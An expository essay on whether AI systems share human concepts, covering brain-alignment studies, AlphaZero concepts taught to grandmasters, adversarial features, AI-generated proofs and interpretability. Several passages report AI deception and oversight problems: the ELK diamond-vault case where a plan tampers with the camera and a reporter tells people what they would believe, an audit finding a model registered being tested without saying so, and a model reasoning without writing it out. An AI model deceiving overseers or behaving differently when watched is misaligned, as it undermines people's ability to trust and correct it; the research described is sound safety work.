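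People and models can also give things similar ratings but differ in which of those things they treat as similar. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked 211 students and several models to rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic each one was. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang such as "This food is gas", meaning the food is very good. The researchers compared people's and models' average ratings for each type of sentence, and then which sentences each treated as similar.

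GPT-4's average ratings usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 with people's. In the first experiment, its pattern of similarities between sentences had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.85 with the human pattern, while two groups of students agreed with each other almost perfectly. The gap between GPT-4 and people was widest for idioms and slang. Three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters matched the human pattern about equally well. Agreement improved when the researchers told models to stay within the rating scale and explain each answer in a sentence, which suggests that part of the original gap came from how models answered and not from what they understood.

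### Comparisons with brain activity

Researchers can also compare a model's codes with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Most of the studies gave a person and a model the same text, fitted a linear formula that predicted the person's brain activity from the model's codes, and tested the formula on new text. A model's brain score measures how accurate these predictions are.

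The review concludes that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. Several studies found higher brain scores for larger models, and one found that instruction tuning raised scores by an average of 6 percent. But a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, came close to the highest score of models trained on billions. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) similarly reports that models with 3 billion parameters scored as high as those with 7 to 14 billion. Models can therefore keep improving at language long after their brain scores have leveled off.

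Even the earlier rise may partly be an artifact, because the wider codes of larger models give the formula more ways to match the brain data. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested this with two sets of fMRI recordings and three sets of reading times. In their first experiment, larger models made better predictions on three of the five datasets, as earlier work had found. They then repeated the test with networks that had not been trained on any language, and the larger ones usually made better predictions too.

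When Lin and colleagues measured only what training added, the benefit of size disappeared or reversed. On most datasets, training added almost nothing once models reached a few billion parameters. They suggest that larger models may process sentences less and less as people do. Their method alone can't confirm this, because training also has less to add when an untrained network already predicts much of what the formula can capture. But it does show that rising brain scores are weak evidence of humanlike concepts unless researchers compare trained models with untrained ones of the same size.

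Training a model to resemble the brain raises a similar problem. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes models that learned to match fMRI responses to 627 sentences while still training to predict words. Their similarity to the brain data rose from 0.095 to 0.337. But when the researchers shuffled the responses among the sentences, the score still reached 0.31, and random noise gave the same result. Most of the final score therefore did not depend on how the brain responded to particular sentences.

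*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) took the opposite approach and trained models to resemble the brain less. In one test, which used BERT and brain recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the model's fit to brain activity fell significantly for six participants, but its ability to predict words did not change significantly. Two systems can therefore predict words about equally well while their internal codes differ in how closely they match human brain activity.

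In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence in networks trained on brain recordings. Six people had watched three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory* while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers compared 14 EEG networks with one another and with networks that processed the video or written descriptions of the scenes. To rule out similarity that came only from gradual changes over time, they shifted one recording relative to the other and measured how much agreement remained.

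EEG networks that captured more general features of brain activity agreed more with other EEG networks, though the number of parameters didn't reliably predict agreement. The better networks also agreed more with language models about the overall arrangement of scenes, but not about which scenes were nearest neighbors. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for vision and language models, where only agreement about neighbors kept growing. Waehner and colleagues suggest that neighboring scenes in EEG reflect simple sights and sounds, while the overall arrangement reflects meaning. They didn't test that explanation, and their study covered only six people and one television series, so we can't tell how general the pattern is.

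### Better recognition and a worse fit to primate vision

Neural networks that are better at recognizing images can be worse at predicting brain activity. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre examined how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain that helps recognize objects. Networks that were better at labeling photographs in the ImageNet collection used to also be better at predicting these neurons' activity. The trend reversed at about 70 percent accuracy, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already pointed to this decline.

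Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with recordings of neurons in monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 labeled objects about as accurately as people, and 4 did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, differences in size, training data or type of design did not explain which ones matched the neurons better.

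They also tested what evidence networks use. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a photograph they considered important for recognizing the object. The researchers compared these areas with the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In the best match, the pixels explained about half of the variation in people's choices, but more accurate networks matched people much less closely. Some of these relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

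This comes closer to testing how a category is used than most of the other studies do. A person and a network may both label a photograph "dog", but the network may have relied on the grass. If most photographs of dogs in a collection include grass, that is a real pattern, and a network that uses it can predict labels with fewer errors. But when the dog is indoors, the network will make mistakes that a person would not. Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the areas people had highlighted, which made their decisions more humanlike and improved their match to the neurons. So neural networks don't inevitably drift away from primate vision.

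Later evidence complicates the claim that newer vision systems are worse models of the brain. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than a thousand short videos. V-JEPA 2, a recent family of networks trained on a large collection of videos, scored highest overall. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Linsley and colleagues compared recordings of monkeys' neurons with networks tuned to label photographs, and related the match only to labeling accuracy. Together, the studies suggest that how well a network matches the brain depends more on what it learns to do than on how recent or powerful it is.

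But Höfling and colleagues also found that high scores reveal little about how a network works. In many brain regions, networks with very different designs and training goals tied for the best score. With a fitted linear formula, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The researchers therefore added a stricter test, based on how closely each region of the visual brain resembles each of the others. This profile of resemblances is very similar from person to person. A network layer that really resembled a region should have the same profile, but even layers from top-scoring networks often lacked it. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict brain activity well without being a good model of how the brain sees.

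### What everyday concepts reveal about more capable systems

All of these tests treat human answers or human and animal brains as the standard, so a system that knows more than people can lose points for it. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but most people would say that a crocodile is more like a lizard than like a robin. A system that grouped animals by descent would therefore get a lower score, even though descent is a real pattern that predicts many facts about anatomy and genes. A researcher who saw only the score could not tell this system from one that knew little about animals.

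The tests use objects, words and sentences that people already understand, and check whether a system treats them as people do. They can show that the system lacks a human concept or structures it differently, but they can't detect concepts that the system has and people don't. For example, a system could get a perfect score on birds and furniture even if it also had a million categories that people had never thought of.

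Researchers could learn more by testing how people and models use a category to draw new conclusions. For example, they could say that robins have a certain enzyme and ask which other animals probably have it. Someone who relies on everyday resemblance might choose sparrows and then bats, while someone who relies on descent would choose crocodiles before bats. Both could agree perfectly about which animals are birds and which birds are typical. This difference matters in practice because people who give an AI system an instruction about birds need to know which cases it will extend the instruction to. Such tests would still start from human words, however. To find patterns that people have no words for, researchers have to start from tasks where a system succeeds and people fail, and work out which patterns the system is using.

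## Patterns that capable systems use and people do not

A chess program and a grandmaster see the same board and both play to win, so any difference in the patterns they use must come from their resources and experience, not their interests or senses. If a stronger program uses a pattern that people miss, people may be able to learn it once someone shows it to them, or they may be able to check that it works but not use it themselves. There could also be patterns that people can neither check nor use, and those would be the hardest to find.

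### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores what might follow each move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people lack and tried to teach those concepts to top players.

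They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal codes. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. They looked for a list of numbers v such that, at every step,

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

Here z⁺ is the network's code for a position in the chosen line, z⁻ is its code for the matching position in a worse line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Many lists satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the program had probably learned the ideas behind those moves late.

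The method worked almost perfectly on simple concepts that people had labeled, such as which pieces were on the board. For concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program, its conditions held in only about three-quarters of new cases. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a known strategic theme when the researchers pushed its codes in the direction for that theme, so at least some of these directions affect how it plays.

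Many of the candidate concepts were probably familiar or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. This teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then compared about 17,000 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from top human games. They counted a concept as novel if the codes from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the codes from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

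The novelty test measures what AlphaZero's network encodes when it processes human games, which may differ from what the players were thinking. A grandmaster could know an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and afterward tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

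| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. A more serious problem is that no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues ran that comparison only on the student network, which learned much less from random positions. The players may therefore have learned specific concepts, or only a general lesson, such as to consider moves that look unnatural.

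Four people are too few to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, but they could be enough to show that some people can learn some of them, since one clear case would do. The players' comments are better evidence for this than their scores. In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoked a pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move but understood AlphaZero's idea after reading the calculations. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept beforehand and two of four new ones afterward.

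Another concept was to play for space and active pieces despite having less material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Such a player can check the pattern by following the program's analysis but can't yet use it reliably. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

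Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules that guide what they look at, such as controlling the center, developing their pieces and bringing the king to safety. AlphaZero breaks these rules more readily. If that is right, its new patterns are made largely of familiar parts, which would help explain why strong players could learn some of them. The human rules are still real patterns, because they let players find reasonable moves in seconds without AlphaZero's search.

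### Image features that people can't see

A change too slight for people to notice can make a neural network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes exploit patterns that really predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions. They called these patterns non-robust features because small changes to an image can destroy or reverse them.

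To test this, they altered each training photograph slightly until a trained network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog was now labeled "cat". They trained a new network on the relabeled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. It did much better than chance, even though people would have called nearly all of its training labels wrong. It had learned something about real cats from imperceptible changes to pictures of other things. In a stricter version, they gave every class its own fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would have answered wrongly in the test. The new network still did better than chance.

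By Dennett's standard, these features are real patterns in the photographs, because an observer who can detect them needs fewer bits to record the labels of new images. People can't use the features by eye, but they can check that the features work by training a network and counting its correct answers.

It is less clear what the features are patterns of. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that they could be properties of the world that human perception misses, or artifacts of how neural networks process data. A lens flare, for example, is an artifact. Nothing in the scene has its shape, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Artifacts can therefore be useful, but a scientist who mistook one for an object would look for the wrong thing. The distinction matters in fields such as protein folding, where networks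 make predictions from data that people can't interpret unaided. Buckner connects it to the problem of induction, because a feature that has predicted well may fail under new conditions.

Later experiments have given each reading some support. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to several researchers who had replicated and extended the original work. One of them, Preetum Nakkiran, made adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are simply bugs, but their original claim requires only that some adversarial examples contain predictive features.

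*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether the features also help networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They helped much less than features people can see, and the study concluded that they are closer to shortcuts for one style of training. This favors the artifact reading, because we would expect a real property of cats to help many kinds of learner. But a network that learns by reconstructing pictures gains little from recording details that barely change them. A stronger test, based on Ladyman's idea of triangulation, would be to look for the same features in photographs from different cameras and collections. If they disappeared, they would probably be patterns in how people had made the original collection rather than in the animals.

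### What mathematicians learned from OpenAI's proofs

Mathematics offers a better test of whether people can adopt a pattern that a machine found, because a proof lays out its reasoning. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 operations in 1969, and decades of work lowered the exponent to about 2.371. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several outside researchers have since re-proved it.

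One of them, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rebuilt the method from a step in OpenAI's proof. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by several others, P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_{c+1}. Pass combines neighboring polynomials into c differences of the form P₁ − zP₂, where multiplying by z moves every coefficient up one place. After multiplying each difference by A, we shift the results and add them:

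(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}.

The terms in the middle cancel. This leaves one product at each end and, if c is large enough, a row of empty places between them. The trick is to fill the empty places with part of one more product, so that c multiplications give c + 2 useful results. The price is that each polynomial becomes slightly longer. OpenAI's proof used a version that gets three results from one multiplication, and Pass found the general rule. Repeating the step in many variables gives any exponent above

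(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which beats the earlier record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. OpenAI had proved that fast methods exist without constructing one. Pass gives an explicit method, but it would be faster only for extremely large grids.

People could clearly learn this pattern once they had seen it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. It also proves that the ingredients of the argument, combined by its usual rules, can never give an exponent below 9/4, and describes what a new ingredient would need to do to get around this barrier. These results took more than following the proof line by line. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication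 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another account of the proof.

Pass, however, used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study the proof and try out ideas. He credits it with one of the encodings, though the main ideas were his own. The case therefore shows that experts can absorb a machine's method with AI assistance, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so alone.

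A few weeks earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists warned that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, others would usually spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The medalists fear that as solutions come ever faster, there will be no time for this. Work on the faster multiplication method shows that solutions can still be discussed and simplified, and quickly, but this is only one example, and the problem is very famous. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician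 can fully absorb.

On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can beat 9/4, which settles the exponent exactly. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. The proof shows that any method that beat 9/4 could be used to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than is possible. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the computer-checkable version, which passed two separate checking programs. But Maier had found no public assessment by a specialist as of November 30. Mathematicians can check the proof by running a program, and they can rely on the theorem, but nobody outside OpenAI has yet shown that they can use its ideas elsewhere. This may soon change, since the proof was only 11 days old at the time of the audit, and Amanov and colleagues needed about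 three weeks to publish their account of the method that achieves 9/4.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) gives OpenAI's 166-page work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, as an example of a proof that people could presumably read but that nobody was known to have read in full. It predicts that later proofs will be too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because training rewards a proof for passing the checker and not for being readable. This argument holds if developers reward nothing else, but they could also reward clarity.

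AI systems can share a preference for proof routes that people tend not to take, even where people could follow them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI-generated and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the results each proof cites. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and the pattern held across different models. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs.

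### Why published cases favor recognizable patterns

Every stage of the AlphaZero study made success more likely. The researchers looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, kept those that another network could learn, chose clear examples and taught them to some of the world's best players. We can't tell how many of the rejected candidates were patterns that people can't learn, because the filters also removed familiar ideas and directions with no general meaning.

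Mathematicians likewise choose which machine proofs to study, and they start with famous results and arguments they can make progress on. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches OpenAI's release of hundreds of manuscripts for what it calls instruments, such as new objects, inequalities and ways of building a proof that might be useful elsewhere. This is a good way to spread new methods, but readers can find only those they recognize as methods. Proofs also suit human readers unusually well, since each step has to follow rules that people wrote. A system that predicts the weather or a person's behavior can succeed without producing any such steps.

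Research on the inside of language models has a similar bias. *Xeno-Interpretability* points out that many techniques start with a human label, such as "deception", and search for the matching activity. They are therefore best at finding concepts that models and people share. The paper proposes locating internal patterns separately from interpreting them. Researchers might then detect a pattern reliably, alter it and measure the effect on the model's behavior, even if they couldn't say what it represents or use it in their own thinking.

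*Xeno-Interpretability* also argues that an idealized network has more possible distinctions than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions must be indescribable. That doesn't show that any real network uses one of them. A trained network's program and weights are a finite description of whatever it computes, even if nobody could understand the computation by reading them. The paper accepts that only experiments can show which distinctions models use.

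None of these cases is a confirmed example of a pattern that people can neither check nor use. There could hardly be one, because confirming that a particular pattern exists is a way of checking it, so the lack of examples isn't evidence that such patterns are rare. Non-robust features show that people can discover patterns they can't perceive, but researchers noticed those features because they caused conspicuous mistakes. Researchers would be less likely to notice a hidden pattern that only helped a system.

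Researchers could still get indirect evidence by teaching players every concept they managed to extract from AlphaZero, then measuring how much of its advantage remained when the program had to play without searching ahead. A large gap would suggest that the network relies on patterns nobody has extracted, though it could also mean that people can't apply what they have learned quickly or consistently enough. To estimate how often people can learn a system's patterns, researchers would need to choose a random sample of the system's successes before knowing whether anyone could explain them, give experts a fixed amount of time with each, and publish the experts' failures along with their successes.

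## Translating, teaching and reshaping concepts

The words in people's instructions to an AI system may not exactmatch any of the concepts the system uses to make decisions. A hospital that asks a system to keep patients comfortable, for example, relies on it to agree with a nurse, in most cases, about when a patient is comfortable. When the concepts match poorly, people can try to translate the system's concepts into their own, learn the system's concepts, or train the system to use theirs. How well each approach works depends partly on whether the mismatch comes from differences in noise tolerance, resources or interests.

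### When an agent replaces its model of the world

A mismatch can arise even if an agent starts with its designers' concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

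His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and use the old goal to score the result. If U(o) is the value of old state o, and φ(o|s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to o, the value of s is

U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U(o).

To find φ, de Blanc borrows from bisimulation. A program translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. It does the same in reverse, starting from the old model, and adjusts both translations until these indirect predictions match each model's direct predictions as closely as possible. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent.

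De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation he found and the values that translation would give if the goal were instead to stand on the old third square.

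| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal becomes ambiguous. The translation favors the new fourth square, which, like the old third square, is one step from the right end, but the designer might have meant the third square from the left.

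The translation can preserve a goal even when it predicts badly. An agent that moves right from the new second square reaches the new third. The translation maps the new second square to the old second, where moving right leads to the old third. The old third then maps back to the new third with a probability of only 28 percent and to the new fourth with a probability of 72 percent.

In this example, the mismatch comes from better information about the world, not from different interests. But the method gives every square equal weight, so it can't favor the differences that matter to the designer. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent's senses and actions stay the same. Defining goals by what the agent perceives would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc objects that a reward signal only stands in for the changes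 people want and that an agent may manipulate it.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

Designers can translate between two corridors because they can read both models. They usually can't read what a large neural network has learned, so they might train it to answer questions instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why its answers could be misleading. The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

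"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake could look as good as one that stops a thief. To predict the video correctly, the network would probably have to represent the swap somehow, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

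The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions, and to train it on cases people understand. Two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, and the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, training would favor the human simulator, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

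Better training answers help only up to a point. The person who tampered with the camera could supply the answers, or AI assistants could help people understand more complicated plans. But a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person instead of an ordinary viewer. The problem remains, as a mismatch of resources, if the predictor has learned something that people and their assistants could not learn with a similar amount of computation.

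Designers could also penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to show how this could fail. Suppose the predictor tracks individual cells while people know only objects and how they behave. A direct translator needs the cell pattern for every object. A five-cell glider's pattern is short, but listing the cells of large enough objects could take more bits than describing how people reason about them, in which case the penalty would favor the human simulator.

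Another approach looks for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose some plans use the computer's memory in a way that looks harmless but often corrupts the camera's picture. With these plans, tampering succeeds 49 percent of the time, and the vault stops the thief 1 percent of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half the videos. People who don't know about the memory trick would think tampering and a successful defense equally likely whenever the diamond looked safe. On average, a human simulator would therefore give each a probability of about 25 percent, although the diamond is really safe only 1 percent of the time. It would almost never report both, while two unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 percent of the time. This missing overlap could reveal the simulator, but a more elaborate reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

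Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, so their examples show that these methods offer no guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. If the diamond's presence were a natural latent, a translation would exist under the theorem's conditions, but training could still produce a reporter that doesn't use it.

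### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also train a model to translate a network's activity into text without giving it human answers to imitate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the original model into text. The other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The researchers used this method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output, and supported these findings with other methods.

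This training removes the direct incentive to say what a person would believe. But it doesn't explicitly reward text for being true or easy to understand, and the two copies could in principle start using words in ways that readers would misunderstand. The reconstruction error is also a distortion measure that someone chose. If it counts all differences between the numbers equally, a text could allow a good reconstruction while omitting the one detail that shows whether the diamond is safe. Readers therefore have to check whether the text is accurate enough for their purpose as well as on average.

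Plausibility alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, much as a brain scan once showed a signal in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

Anthropic's researchers now put more effort into translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic already uses translation tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A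 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its thinking from what it writes.

### New words for a model's concepts

Some of a model's concepts may not fit any short English description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for them, and for human concepts that models handle badly. They argue that familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts where the model has only similar ones. If a model's concept of "sentiment" had its own name, researchers would be more likely to check how it differs from their own.

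Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to Google's Gemma model and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contained the word. The rest of the model stayed the same, so the word had no effect unless someone used it.

Two of their experiments taught Gemma a human concept. In one, they asked for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never complied when the prompt used the ordinary word "ensure", but often did when a trained word replaced it. In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 percent chance of finding the right number within ten tries, but Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that its chance was only about 20 percent even after 100. A new word for varied answers greatly improved its chances.

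A third experiment went in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for whatever separated the highest-scoring answer from the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma gave the "extremely" good ones an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2.

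The first two experiments show that a new word can control a model, but they don't teach people anything about the model's concepts. The third teaches them that Gemma favors enthusiastic answers and disfavors refusals, but that is easy to say in ordinary English, so people don't gain a new concept from it either.

Hewitt and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a long description is a poor substitute for a word, since nobody wants to define "house" every time they mention one. Like Brown's rule, a new word takes effort at first and saves effort only if people use it often enough. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too precise to use often, while a word like "thing" conveys very little. Choosing what a new word should cover therefore partly means choosing how much noise to tolerate.

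New words help less when the mismatch comes from a difference in resources. Someone can use a word to get better answers from a model and still not recognize what the word refers to, like the person who borrowed "flurg" from the angels. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a learner must already be close to understanding a concept, and they note that the learners in the AlphaZero study were some of the world's best chess players.

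### Training vision models on human judgments

People could instead change the system's concepts. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) did this with image-processing networks. These networks often distinguished similar things well but did not organize broad categories as people do. In one network, pictures of lizards had codes close to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colors or backgrounds.

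In an existing dataset, people had picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers used these choices to fit a formula that converted one large network's codes into more humanlike ones. The converted codes predicted 61.7 percent of people's choices on new examples. The practical limit is about 66.7 percent, because people often disagree. The researchers then used this "teacher" to label a huge number of image triplets that no person had labeled, and trained other networks to reproduce the labels and their uncertainty. They also penalized large changes to each network's weights, to preserve some of what it had already learned.

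To test the results, they asked 473 people to choose the odd one out in new triplets of images. The table shows how often the networks chose the same image as most people did. Guessing would match the majority about 33 percent of the time.

| What the images compare | Networks before training | Networks after training | One person compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
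| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The trained networks matched the majority judgment on broad categories more often than a typical person did. They also became uncertain about many of the triplets that people took longest to judge. After training, the networks placed lizards closer to other animals.

The changes also helped the networks classify images. The researchers tested four networks on ten image collections, giving them one labeled example of each class, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. All the networks they tested also did better on a set of natural photographs that often mislead AI systems, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

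This approach suits a mismatch of interests. Common training methods reward a network for telling similar images apart but do little to reward it for representing lizards as similar to fish. Training on human judgments changes which differences count, but it also carries over the limits of what people notice. Most people would judge a diamond and a good glass copy to be nearly identical, and a network that learned to give them nearly identical codes would be more humanlike but less useful for guarding the diamond in the vault. The similarity between lizards and plants in the original network could also be valuable to a biologist who studies camouflage.

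Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments contain flaws and vary between people and cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. Their tests of usefulness could easily miss lost distinctions, because the image collections mostly use categories that people have already named. The distinctions may also survive in a less prominent form. One could check this directly by measuring how accurately texture, material or other neglected properties can be recovered from a network's codes before and after training.

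Keeping both the original and the humanlike codes may be safer. The researchers created the teacher by applying a formula to the original network's codes, leaving the network itself unchanged. An engineer could therefore use the humanlike codes to interpret instructions and the original ones to detect differences that people overlook. This takes more memory, and someone still has to decide which version to trust when they conflict.

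### How much shared data and tasks help

This effort may be less necessary if AI systems already share most human concepts. A system trained on human text has to predict how people use words like "diamond" and "comfortable". It also often works on tasks that people chose, and it has to make the distinctions those tasks require. These are good reasons to expect considerable overlap between its concepts and ours, at least for everyday things.

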